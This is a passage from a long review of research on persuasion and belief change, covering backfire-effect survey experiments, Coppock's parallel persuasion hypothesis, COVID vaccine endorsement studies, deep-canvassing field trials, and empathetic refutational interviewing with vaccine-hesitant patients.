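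The BBC programme comes closest to a fair comparison, because all five travellers met the same experts. It would support McRaney's explanation if Veitch was the only one with a new circle of friends, but the published accounts concentrate on him and contain little about the social lives of the other four. The interviews by Matthias and colleagues have a similar gap. They identified nine suitable people, but two refused at once out of suspicion and three agreed and then withdrew. People who still feared their old community, or still distrusted universities, may have left that community for different reasons.

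Memory is a further difficulty, and Veitch has stressed different things at different times. In 2011 he told Slate that the supposed conspirators had turned out to be "normal family men" and that the change was less about technical evidence than about becoming less paranoid. Slate placed the decisive moment in a conversation with a demolition expert on top of the rebuilt 7 World Trade Center. By the time he met McRaney, he credited the grieving relatives with confirming his doubts. In an interview with the website Cracked, which SamBST posted on the forum Metabunk, he recalled an architect explaining that the towers' designers had planned for an empty airliner flying slowly. These accounts could all be true, but a writer could choose one of them to support an explanation based on evidence, sympathy or a change of outlook.

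McRaney gives a reason to distrust such explanations. He told Clearer Thinking about patients whose surgeons had partly cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When researchers showed a disturbing picture only to the half that cannot speak, the patient recoiled but, when asked why, blamed something like a bad lunch. McRaney argues that everyone invents reasons in this way without noticing. If he is right, Veitch may not know why he changed his mind. The book even describes voters who shifted their position while talking to a canvasser without realising it. Their answers before and after the conversation showed the change, but an interviewer who asked them about it a year later would not have learned of it.

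## Survey experiments that give people evidence against their views

People who changed their minds without noticing can't tell an interviewer why. A survey experiment avoids this problem by showing evidence to a random half of the participants, then asking everyone what they think. The difference between the two groups' answers is the effect of the evidence. Prediction 1, that evidence alone fails or backfires, is well known in large part because of a study of the death penalty that had no control group and a study of news corrections whose striking results came from a few dozen students.

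### The death penalty study

Lord, Ross and Lepper chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates for their 1979 study. The students read the results of two invented studies with conflicting findings. After each result, they read about that study's methods and its critics and wrote a short essay on it. During the experiment, they also rated how far their own views had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8. Overall, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points less favourable.

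Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, tested this conclusion with new experiments. In an appendix, Guess and Coppock (2020) describe an exact replication of the original study with 118 Americans recruited online. Supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against, which matches the original result. Guess and Coppock still reject Lord and colleagues' conclusion because of how the original study measured change and because every student in it read the same evidence.

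When people are asked how much their view has changed, they may restate the view instead. A woman who would rate her support at 6 out of 7 both before and after reading may say she is now more in favour, as the nearest way of saying that the other side hasn't convinced her. Researchers can avoid this by asking for her position both times and subtracting. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization on capital punishment in the changes that people reported, but according to Guess and Coppock, no repeat of the study that measured positions directly has found it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people infrequently move from a moderate to a more extreme position after reading mixed evidence.

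Measuring positions before and after can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of writing the essays or of news since the first survey. Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned different evidence to 683 people, 287 supporters and 396 opponents of the death penalty. Each person read two invented studies. Both found that the death penalty reduces crime, both found that it increases crime, or one of these findings was paired with the other or with an inconclusive result. On a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, people who read two studies in favour of it ended about one point higher than people who read two against it, among both supporters and opponents. The same experiment showed polarization when participants described their own change, but showed supporters and opponents moving in the same direction when the researchers compared the random groups.

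Both sides also responded more to unwelcome evidence than to welcome evidence. Each study against deterrence lowered supporters' belief by 0.36 points, while each study in favour raised it by 0.12. Opponents' belief rose by 0.31 points for each study in favour and fell by 0.20 for each one against. This may be because people near one end of a scale have little room to move further that way, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply ignore unwelcome evidence.

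### Corrections that seemed to backfire

Nyhan and Reifler (2010) named the backfire effect in *When Corrections Fail*. In autumn 2005 the two political scientists had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news story in which President Bush defended the Iraq war by citing the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students, chosen at random, also read a one-paragraph correction reporting the CIA's finding that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and no programme to make them when the war began. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among the other students, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it.

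The study included only 33 conservatives. If about half of them read the correction, the gap between 32% and 64% is roughly five students. Conservatives could also have accepted the correction and still agreed with the survey statement. The statement was that Iraq had weapons that Saddam Hussein "was able to hide or destroy" just before the invasion, and the correction mentioned that he had destroyed stockpiles in the 1990s, which they could have read as partial confirmation.

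In spring 2006 Nyhan and Reifler tested three corrections on 197 students. They asked a simpler question about Iraq, and this time the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue backfired: agreement with the claim rose from 36% to 67% among 60 conservatives. A correction of the claim that Bush had banned stem cell research worked on centrists and conservatives but did not change liberals' beliefs. Labelling the stories as coming from the *New York Times* or from Fox News made no detectable difference. Nyhan and Reifler called for tests on people other than students, and noted that all the backfires they found were among conservatives.

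### Larger tests

Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter applied the same design to many other issues. According to Guess and Coppock, an early version of Wood and Porter's paper covered 36 corrections and found a backfire in one. Even if none of the corrections had any effect, chance would produce about one statistically significant backfire in 36 tests. In their book *False Alarm* (2020), Porter and Wood tested more than fifty corrections, and Coppock reports that none backfired. Nyhan and Reifler themselves joined Wood and Porter on another study, which Coppock cites as evidence that backfire is not the norm. The political scientist John Sides thinks that this collaboration and Coppock's book "really tipped the scales against backlash effects".

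Some apparent exceptions remain. Guess and Coppock note that Nyhan and colleagues found in 2014 that correcting a vaccine myth reduced the intention to vaccinate among people already averse to vaccination, and that a second study found the same in 2015. They find David Redlawsk's mock primary less convincing, because the boost a candidate seemed to get from a little bad news was too small to distinguish from zero.

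Guess and Coppock ran experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, looking for backlash where theory suggests it should be strongest. The gun control experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, about ten days after the mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Participants saw charts from an invented study in which states with stricter gun laws had either fewer or more gun deaths and injuries, while a control group saw no charts. In the minimum wage experiment, 1,170 people watched two videos that both favoured an increase, both opposed one, or took opposite sides.

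| What people saw | Outcome | Change among supporters | Change among opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for gun control | Support for stricter laws | +1 percentage point | +2 points |
| Evidence against gun control | Support for stricter laws | −7 points | −3 points |
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage | Preferred hourly wage | +$1.40 | +$0.60 |
| Two videos against a higher minimum wage | Preferred hourly wage | −$1.70 | −$0.70 |
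| Two studies finding that executions deter | Belief in deterrence, 1 to 7 | +0.24 | +0.62 |
| Two studies finding that they don't | Belief in deterrence, 1 to 7 | −0.72 | −0.40 |

The gun control figures are relative to people who saw no evidence, and the others are relative to people who saw one item from each side. Several of these changes, particularly those on gun control, are too small to distinguish from chance. But across all the outcomes measured, 23 of 24 estimates were in the direction of the evidence.

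These averages could hide some people who moved away from the evidence, so Guess and Coppock accept that their design could show backlash but not rule it out. As a partial check, they compared how widely the answers were spread in each group, since people moving in opposite directions would widen the spread. The evidence on gun control did not widen it, and the evidence on the death penalty hardly did. One pair of opposing minimum wage videos did, though that could also happen if everyone moved the same way by different amounts. Only the subgroup who rated gun control as unimportant showed a hint of backlash, although theories of motivated reasoning predict it among those who care most. The hint disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

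### Both sides move and the gap stays

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock generalizes these findings into the hypothesis that persuasive information moves opposing groups in the same direction by similar amounts. By persuasive information, he means facts and arguments meant to move an attitude in a particular direction. Something like a newspaper opinion piece or a video advertisement typically shifts attitudes by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation.

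Persuasion can change many people's views and still leave a country divided. Suppose 30% of one party and 70% of the other support a carbon tax, and an article raises support by five points in each. Support rises to 35% and 75%, so the gap is still 40 points. If the parties are the same size, overall support has gone from 50% to 55%, which could decide a referendum. If instead the first party reads only an article against the tax and the second only an article in favour, each with a five-point effect, support becomes 25% and 75%. The gap grows to 50 points, even though nobody resisted the evidence they read.

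In Coppock's own leading example, Republicans and Democrats did not move fully in parallel. He, Emily Ekins and David Kirby showed some participants a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, argued for taxing all income at a single rate. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised Republicans' support by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats' by 0.54. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 and 0.29 points. Both parties moved towards the article's position in both samples, so there was no backfire. But the online Republicans moved about twice as far as the online Democrats, a difference that chance would rarely produce, and the gap between the parties in that sample widened by more than half a point.

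Coppock regards such differences as politically minor. Sides doubts this in *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of the book by five political scientists. He asks whether one party moving two or three times as far as the other is parallel persuasion, or whether motivated reasoning is holding one side back. Unequal movement matters politically because it can narrow or widen the gap between the parties even when both move in the same direction.

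Opinion on same-sex marriage in the United States appears to have moved in parallel across groups. Coppock reports that support rose between 2001 and 2017 in all 19 demographic groups that the Pew Research Center tracked. It rose by 30 points among Democrats and 19 among Republicans, so the parties ended further apart even though both moved in the same direction. On abortion, the parties held almost identical average views in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved in opposite directions. Coppock cautions that polls like these don't record which messages people saw, and that each poll interviews different people. Some of the divergence on abortion may have come from people changing parties to match their views.

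### Evidence and endorsements

Coppock's hypothesis excludes group cues, a very common kind of political message about who supports what. An earlier draft of the book uses an imaginary family dinner to show the difference between group cues and arguments. A conservative uncle argues for a border wall, and a progressive relative ends up liking the wall slightly less, because she now associates it with people like him. She also becomes slightly more willing to spend money on other border security, because some of his points about it were reasonable. Her liking for the uncle falls from 90 to 8 out of 100. Coppock thinks people often mistake this anger for a failure to persuade, when someone can dislike an argument and its author and still be persuaded by it.

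Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, compared endorsements with information in ten experiments on COVID-19 with 85,191 respondents between 2020 and 2022. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, they described a safe, free vaccine to 14,946 people and varied who endorsed it. About two-thirds of those who read of no endorser said they would probably take it. An endorsement from President Donald Trump lowered that share by 9 points overall, reducing it among Democrats but raising it among strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised it by about 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, the drop and the polarization disappeared.

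By April 2021 the researchers could test endorsements only on people who were still unvaccinated. Endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered these people's intentions to get vaccinated by about 10 and 11 points respectively, among both Democrats and Republicans. The researchers had not expected this. One explanation they suggest is that these people took any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine, much like the suspicious listener who becomes more convinced of danger when an agency reassures her.

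Facts about COVID-19 and its vaccines never polarized the parties, but they often had no clear effect. In two experiments in September 2021, information about a more contagious variant had no detectable effect on unvaccinated adults. A year later, a message warning of a winter surge and reminding people that boosters protect against severe illness raised intentions to get a booster by 8 points among vaccinated adults who had not yet had one. It raised parents' intentions to get boosters for their vaccinated children by 16 points, but its effect for unvaccinated children was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

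In these experiments, information worked on people who had already accepted a COVID-19 vaccine but not on those who had refused one. Timing, topic and wording also differed between the experiments, so refusal may not explain the difference. The booster message mentioned doctors, researchers and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so part of its effect could have come from expert endorsement. In two of the five information experiments, the researchers could not rule out a ten-point difference between the parties' responses.

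### A belief tied to party identity

Trust in American elections is a harder test, because many Republicans now treat doubt about the 2020 result as part of being Republican. Short corrections had mostly failed to increase that trust. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues, in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, cite one study in which fact-checks of Trump's fraud claims did not raise Republicans' confidence, and another in which debunking particular claims about an Arizona election did not change voters' broader belief in fraud.

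Stagnaro and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had given people too little evidence. In the four days before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 871 conservative Republicans to one of two online courses. The election course had about 24 modules on topics such as ballot handling and non-citizen voting, with graphics, an AI tutor, and a reward for learning the facts. The control course had the same features and reward but taught how the branches of government work. Participants knew that the researchers would not pay them for changing their beliefs.

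On a scale from 0 to 100, the election course raised confidence in American elections by about 10 points and confidence in the 2020 result by about 11. Among participants who started below the midpoint, both gains were about 15 points, with effect sizes close to 0.9. Participants also became more confident about the coming election, which the course did not discuss. The effects were still present two weeks later. By then Trump had won, which may have reassured Republicans in both groups, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the level of confidence in either.

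These effects are far larger than the tenth of a standard deviation that Coppock treats as typical, and they count heavily against the strong version of the claim. People who scored better on the final quiz also changed their beliefs more, but only in the election course, as one would expect if learning the facts caused the change. The researchers did not assign people to learn more or less, so this result is only a correlation.

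The course debunked false claims by both Democrats and Republicans, which may have lowered resistance by making it feel less like an attack. Stagnaro and colleagues did not include a one-sided version, so their experiment can't separate the effect of this balance from the effect of the facts. It does show that the effect of a correction lasting a few seconds is a poor guide to how much evidence can change people's beliefs.

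### Bias or strong priors

Most of the updates in these experiments are small, and people disagree about why. Motivated reasoning could keep an update small, but under Bayes' rule, so could a strong prior or distrust of the source. Coppock gives the example of a climate sceptic who expects scientists to report warming whatever the truth. A new report should barely change her belief, and in a survey she would look the same as someone who ignored the report because she hated its conclusion.

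The psychologist Ziva Kunda began her 1990 case for motivated reasoning by admitting that critics could explain all the earlier evidence without any motive. Political scientists have had the same argument about voters. In 1999 Alan Gerber and Donald Green argued that when Democrats and Republicans revise their opinions of a president in parallel, they are acting as unbiased people with different priors would. Larry Bartels replied in 2002 that unbiased people who read the evidence in the same way should eventually agree, so a lasting gap between the parties is a sign of bias. John Bullock pointed out in 2009 that such people need not end up agreeing if what they are judging changes, as a president's performance does.

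The finding that evidence doesn't backfire does not rule out motivated reasoning. In *Conversation Among Critics*, James Druckman stresses that Coppock did not measure or manipulate anyone's motives, or study how people search for information, which is also part of the theory. Andrew Little's models suggest that motives will often weaken the effect of evidence without reversing it, and he thinks this could be why the two sides fail to converge. He thinks it was always a mistake to treat backfire as the main prediction of motivated reasoning.

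Paying people for correct answers is one attempt to change their motive directly, and several studies have found that it makes answers about political facts more accurate. But as Coppock observes, the money might make people want to be right or just make them try harder. The death penalty experiment is a little more informative. If people heavily discounted evidence they disliked, supporters should have moved less than opponents after reading that executions don't deter crime. They moved more, which is evidence against a strong bias on that question. In the flat tax experiment, Democrats moved half as far as Republicans, which is consistent with such a bias, but Democrats could also have had better reasons to doubt a Republican senator.

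### Facts that leave policy views alone

In the death penalty experiment, reading two studies for deterrence rather than two against raised opponents' belief in deterrence by a full point, but raised their support for the death penalty by only about a fifth of a point. Someone who thinks executions are wrong can accept that they prevent murders and still oppose them. Nyhan and Reifler describe similar results from other researchers. Telling Illinois residents the facts about welfare did not change their opinions of welfare policy, and correcting people's estimates of how many immigrants live in the United States had little effect on attitudes to immigration.

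A blunter method worked better in one case. Researchers asked students what share of the national budget went to welfare and what share should, then immediately told some of them the real figure. Those students changed their opinions. The fact may have mattered more because it contradicted a number they had just committed to and bore directly on the policy question. The minimum wage videos also changed policy views, and they presented arguments about the policy itself rather than a single fact behind it.

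### Outside the survey

Coppock finds that the effects in survey experiments fade, with about a third to a half of the average effect remaining after ten days. In the one study that followed people for 30 days, the effect shrank by day 10 but did not shrink further by day 30. The flat tax article kept 80% of its effect on online Republicans and 58% on online Democrats after ten days, but less than half of its effect on the policy professionals.

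People in a survey also read what the researchers give them, while in ordinary life they can ignore it. Guess and Coppock cite research in which many people, given the choice, watched entertainment and avoided all political news. Other research found that Facebook users see and read a good deal of news from the other side, so lack of exposure may be a smaller problem for people who follow politics at all. But outside surveys, a correction usually arrives alongside messages from parties and commentators. Sides doubts that parallel persuasion tells us much about politics if most real messages carry cues about which side they come from. Druckman answers that a message's content can still matter when such cues are present, as experiments by other researchers have found.

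Guess and Coppock suspect, but did not test, that arguments in which each side insults the other could still drive people apart. Surveys are cheap and quick to run, and Sides worries that researchers are producing survey findings far faster than anyone can check them in natural settings, where he expects smaller effects.

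## Field experiments on conversations with voters and patients

Some researchers have tested persuasion in everyday settings, on doorsteps and in doctors' surgeries. Their experiments cover deep canvassing and two kinds of interview for patients who are unsure about vaccines. Most are relevant to prediction 2, that making listeners feel less threatened persuades them where argument alone does not.

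### A faked study and a real one

In December 2014 the journal *Science* published an experiment by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Donald Green, a political scientist at Columbia University. Canvassers from the Los Angeles LGBT Center had talked to voters about same-sex marriage. LaCour and Green reported that these conversations raised support for same-sex marriage and that, when the canvasser was gay, the increase was still there nine months later.

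David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, then graduate students at Berkeley, wanted to run a similar study but could not get voters to answer surveys at anything like the rate LaCour had reported. The survey company he had supposedly used knew nothing of the project. With Peter Aronow of Yale, they then showed that LaCour's starting data closely matched an existing national survey. Green, who had not collected the data, asked *Science* to withdraw the article, and the journal retracted it in May 2015 without LaCour's agreement.

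The canvassers had in fact talked to voters, but nobody had sound evidence that the conversations had any effect. Broockman and Kalla found that evidence in a South Florida study published in 2016. Canvassers told voters stories about transgender people and asked the voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Among the 501 voters in the study, the conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months.

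Kalla and Broockman later estimated the Florida effect at d = 0.16 among everyone who came to the door and gave their name, including people who then ended the conversation, and at d = 0.22 among those who stayed long enough to tell the canvasser their view of the policy. They also pointed out that the trial could not show which part of the conversation had worked. The canvassers listened, showed a video and exchanged stories with voters, but they also explained who transgender people are, and that information alone might have changed some minds.

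### The same arguments with and without stories

To separate these parts, Kalla and Broockman ran three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers reached 6,869 voters in seven places in the United States. The voters include the control groups, whose members had only a short chat about something else.

The first experiment, on unauthorised immigrants, took place in Tennessee and California between August and October 2018, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants heading for the border. The researchers invited 217,600 registered voters to take an online survey that did not mention canvassing, and randomly assigned the 7,870 respondents to one of three conversations.

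In the full version, the canvasser asked for the voter's opinion, and the two exchanged stories about immigrants they knew and about a time when someone had shown them compassion. If the voter said something hostile about immigrants, the canvasser did not express disapproval. The canvasser then corrected common misconceptions and argued for policies that would help immigrants. The short version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the stories, so it resembled an ordinary political canvass. The third group had a one-minute chat on an unrelated subject such as housing. This chat identified the people in that group who answered the door, so that the researchers could compare them with people who answered in the other two groups.

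Surveys followed about a week, a month and four and a half months later. On an index of 13 questions about immigrants and immigration policy, voters who had the full conversation were more favourable than the control group by d = 0.08, averaged over the three surveys. The short version's effect was 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the 0.06 between the two versions less than 1% of the time. The full version also persuaded Republicans.

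The weak effect of arguments alone helps to answer the objection that voters simply gave the survey answers they thought the canvassers wanted. If they had, those who heard only arguments should have done so too.

The two versions differed in length as well as content, with the full conversation averaging 11 minutes and the short one 5. Kalla and Broockman reply that adding material to the short version would have created a new difference, and that longer conversations did no better than shorter ones in their second experiment. This defence is reasonable, but it does not show whether six more minutes of good arguments would have worked.

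Arguments may also have had a small effect in this experiment. In Coppock's survey experiments, the typical effect fades to about d = 0.03 to 0.05 after ten days. Kalla and Broockman began their first follow-up survey four days after the conversation, and their estimate of 0.02 is too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. The results of doorstep trials and survey experiments may therefore conflict less on the effect of arguments than they seem to.

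The second experiment, in four cities in 2016, returned to attitudes towards transgender people and reached 1,858 voters. In one version, canvassers showed a video on their phones in which a transgender woman described how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilet until other customers stepped in. They discussed it with the voter without judging, but neither told nor asked for personal stories. In the other version, they also exchanged personal stories. Each version had an effect of d = 0.08 over the following month. The margin of error on the difference is wide, but there is no sign that voters had to tell their own stories to be persuaded.

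Halfway through the follow-up surveys, the researchers showed everyone an advertisement from the opposing side. The effect on people's answers was much the same before and after the advertisement, so the new attitudes withstood at least one opposing message.

In the third experiment, canvassers phoned people in the same four areas and reached 2,637 of them. Conversations with those assigned to the full call averaged 6.6 minutes. The effect was smaller, at d = 0.04.

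The speaker's background made little difference. In the immigration experiment, the full conversation worked whether or not the canvasser was an immigrant. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion from eight experiments in *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*. This weakens the case for matching canvassers to voters by age or race, but it does not settle whether a speaker from the listener's own political camp has an advantage.

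### How many voters change their minds

Popular accounts often credit deep canvassing with changing the mind of about one voter in ten. For comparison, if attitudes follow a bell curve and half the voters start on the favourable side of its middle, an effect of d = 0.08 would raise the number on that side from 50 to 53 in a hundred.

| Trial | Stories used | Effect on all who answered (d) | Effect on those who began the conversation (d) | Extra favourable voters per 100 who began |
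|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Florida | Canvasser's, voter's and video | 0.16 | 0.22 | 9 |
| Immigrants, full version | Canvasser's and voter's | 0.08 | 0.12 | 5 |
| Immigrants, short version | None | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Transgender people, four cities | Canvasser's, voter's and video | 0.08 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Transgender people, four cities | Video only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Transgender people, by phone | Canvasser's and voter's | 0.04 | 0.08 | 3 |

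The Florida result was close to ten in a hundred among people who began the conversation, while the later trials found three to five in a hundred. Kalla and Broockman think the results differ because the Florida organisation had long practised these conversations and the later groups had never tried them. If they are right, a campaign new to these conversations can expect the smaller figure.

In the immigration experiment's surveys, 33% of voters strongly supported a typical policy after the full conversation, compared with 29% in the control group. The share who supported a typical policy at all rose by only 2.2 points, and the evidence for that increase was weaker. Much of the change was existing supporters becoming firmer. With a 2.2-point increase, canvassers need about 45 answered doors and more than eight hours of conversation for each additional supporter. That time excludes walking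 and waiting, and only about 30% of the people on their list came to the door.

Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to shift public opinion or an election. They add that few other campaign methods have any lasting effect in careful trials, and that most doorstep persuasion has none. If an AI system could hold the conversation, the cost would fall sharply. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with an AI system about either immigration or smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by d = 0.12, about as much as human canvassers achieved, although the study measured this effect immediately after the conversation.

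The method does not work on every subject. Kalla and Broockman mention a door-to-door canvass on abortion in which stories failed to persuade, and they doubt that people can exchange personal stories about climate change as easily. They did not measure whether anyone voted differently or treated immigrants or transgender people better.

### Stories with and without good listening

Kalla and Broockman's full conversation combined a story with a nonjudgmental listener, either of which might persuade. In their theory, both help lower the threat to the voter's self-image. DeMarree, Chang and colleagues also conclude, in their research review *Listening and attitude change*, that people who feel well listened to become more secure, reflect more openly on their own views, and consider perspectives they would otherwise have ignored.

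Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, separated the effects of a persuasive story and good listening. They hired professional canvassers to hold video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans. The subject was whether unauthorised immigrants should pay the lower fees that public universities charge state residents, according to *Does Listening Really Change Minds?* (2025), a BFHU press release about the study. A random half of the participants heard a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. Independently, a random half had a canvasser who practised high-quality listening and didn't judge their opinions. Participants therefore had the story, good listening, both or neither.

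The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the change was still there five weeks later. The effect was the same whether or not the canvasser listened well, so good listening did not make the story more persuasive. Participants did think better of canvassers who listened well, and they processed the conversation more thoroughly.

This is a serious problem for the theory that people change their minds when they feel less threatened, at least when listening is supposed to reduce the threat. According to the theory, respectful listening makes people feel safe, which lets them change their minds. Here the canvassers listened respectfully and people thought better of them, but minds changed no more than they did without it. Other experiments had similar results. In *Harmony in Political Discourse?* (Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues, 2025), people whose partner listened well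 became more open to their political opponents but did not change their political attitudes.

A story may still lower threat because it feels less like pressure than an argument does. But stories also inform people. Someone who has never met an unauthorised immigrant can learn from a story how one came to the country and what a policy would do to her. No trial described here compared a story with an equally long and specific set of facts, so the advantage of stories could come from lower threat, the information in them, or their ability to hold people's attention.

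Listening could also matter in ways that an experiment on video calls misses. Santoro and colleagues' participants had already agreed to a conversation, whereas a canvasser has to keep a stranger from closing the door. Persuaders also have to listen to learn which story to tell or which misunderstanding to correct. The experiment does not support insulting the people one hopes to persuade, because it tested the benefit of listening unusually well, not the harm done by contempt.

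The canvassing trials therefore support prediction 2 only in part. As predicted, conversations that included stories persuaded people, while the same conversations without stories had no detectable effect. But listening, the most obvious way to make someone feel less threatened, added nothing when researchers varied it by itself.

### Interviewing patients about vaccines

Doctors can also try to persuade by listening, using motivational interviewing to draw out a patient's own reasons for change. Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, describe how doctors use it to discuss vaccines. The doctor first builds a relationship in which the patient can speak freely, then finds out what matters most to the patient. The doctor offers information only after this, asking permission beforehand and asking afterwards what the patient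 makes of it. The doctor ends by confirming that the decision belongs to the patient.

Throughout the conversation, the doctor asks open questions, repeats back what the patient has said and listens for any remark in favour of vaccination. If a mother says she doesn't trust the manufacturer but would hate her son to catch measles, she has given her own reason to vaccinate, and the doctor encourages her to say more about it.

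Supporters of motivational interviewing often dismiss the value of facts. *The AIMS approach*, a 2023 paper on conversations about vaccines, quotes the Quebec researcher Arnaud Gagneur's view that flooding parents with facts "seems to be obsolete". Gagneur's team found that parents became more willing to vaccinate after an educational session that used motivational interviewing, but this result can't separate the effect of the conversational style from that of the information. Another of the team's studies, on Quebec maternity wards, compared parents' intentions before and after an interview and had no control group.

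Motivational interviewing also gives doctors no method for dealing with false claims, and Holford and colleagues report that health workers have asked for one. The empathetic refutational interview is meant to provide one, in four steps. Suppose, for example, that a patient says the authorities are overreacting and now recommend a vaccine for every minor illness.

1. *Elicit.* The doctor asks the patient to say more and listens for the attitude root beneath the stated objection. Here it might be a general distrust of medicine.
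2. *Affirm.* The doctor agrees with whatever is reasonable in the worry, for instance that nobody should take medicine they don't need, without endorsing the false claim.
3. *Correct.* The doctor explains what is wrong with the claim in a way that respects the root. Nobody can know in advance how badly an illness will affect them, and the recommended vaccines protect against diseases that can be severe.
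4. *Inform.* The doctor adds facts about the vaccine, such as how it protects the patient and the people around them.

The interview's designers put affirmation before correction because they expect patients to take a correction as a threat if it comes first. Holford (2022), in *Report on Experiments to develop empathetic refutational interview*, still advises doctors to begin by assuming that the patient will have the vaccine, with a phrase such as "Let's administer your vaccinations today", and to use the interview with patients who object. Several studies found this opening more effective than asking whether the patient would like to discuss vaccination.

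### Four online experiments

*The Empathetic Refutational Interview to Tackle Vaccine Misconceptions* (Holford, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments from 2022 that tested the interview's steps. Most of the 2,545 participants were opposed to vaccination or undecided.

The first experiment tested the eliciting step on 226 British people who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. Half explained, cause by cause, why they held their position on anti-vaccination arguments they had endorsed. The other half only listed their reasons. Support for the arguments fell by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in both groups. Only the people who gave full explanations became less sure they could justify their position. Neither group became more favourable to vaccines.

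In the second, 1,100 people read an online exchange in which a man called Tom objected to vaccination and a Dr Jones replied. Half saw a reply that affirmed Tom's worry and then corrected his claim. The rest saw Dr Jones say only that the recommended vaccines are safe and effective. Readers rated the longer reply 5.2 out of 7 for how compelling it was, and the short one 3.7. The gain in support for Dr Jones was largest among people with a negative opinion of the COVID-19 vaccine. But the two groups supported Tom's position equally, and their confidence in vaccines changed by the same amount.

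That comparison also unfairly favours the new method. One reply gave a paragraph of reasons and the other only made an assertion, so the reasons alone, without the empathy, could explain why the first did better.

In the third experiment, 519 people had either the full interview or a control version. Acceptance of vaccines rose by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale with the full interview and by 0.16 with the control, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Willingness to have a yearly COVID-19 booster did not rise significantly more with the full interview than with the control.

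The fourth, with 700 people, is the most informative because it tested parts of the interview separately. One group went through the full interview. Another read the same rebuttal without any affirmation, and in this version Dr Jones began with "That's not true". A third received only facts about vaccines, and a control group saw the one-line reply. The supplement to *The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions* gives the results for each group.

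| What participants received | Change in acceptance of vaccines (seven-point scale) | Change in willingness to have a booster (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| One-line reply | +0.02 | −0.07 |
| Facts only | +0.15 | +0.18 |
| Cold refutation | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Full interview | +0.13 | +0.11 |

Facts alone did slightly better than the full interview on both measures, though the difference could be due to chance. Readers supported the affirming reply more than the cold one (3.8 points versus 3.2), but the differences in trust, in how compelling they found the reply, and in openness to hearing more were too small to distinguish from chance.

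Holford writes in the project report that, across the experiments, willingness to be vaccinated rose consistently among people who saw facts about vaccines and did not change among people who saw none. The kind of fact made no difference.

The University of Bristol's announcement, *Pioneering research reveals empathetic communication can help overcome vaccine hesitancy*, reported that about 12% of participants became more willing to be vaccinated compared with those who received the factual approach, but the averages in the fourth experiment don't support that contrast. It also reported that about 69% of hesitant participants preferred the empathetic style, which is easier to believe because the affirming doctor got better ratings.

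These results closely resemble those of Santoro and colleagues: considerate treatment improved people's opinion of the speaker but barely changed the effect of the message. Schmid (2026), in *Debunking health misinformation with empathy*, proposes that empathy could make corrections more believable by reducing the threat to people's attitude roots, but this remains a hypothesis. The online experiments are a weak test of it because participants mostly read a doctor's replies to someone else, and people may feel little threat when they aren't the ones being contradicted.

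### A trial with Romanian patients

Fasce and colleagues tested both interviews in clinics in Dolj County in south-western Romania. Romania has some of the lowest vaccination rates in Europe, and in 2023 only 6% of eligible girls there had received the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer.

Ten family doctors attended a six-hour course in the empathetic refutational interview, ten attended one in motivational interviewing, and ten had no training. Each doctor then talked about the HPV or flu vaccine with about ten patients who were unwilling or hesitant to get it. Nurses gave 334 patients a questionnaire before and after the conversation.

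| Result | No training | Motivational interviewing | Empathetic refutational interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude to vaccines | +0.28 | +0.96 | +1.23 |
| Change in willingness to be vaccinated | +0.43 | +1.26 | +1.79 |
| Attitude afterwards, adjusted | 5.22 | 5.65 | 5.66 |
| Willingness afterwards, adjusted | 5.46 | 6.06 | 6.24 |

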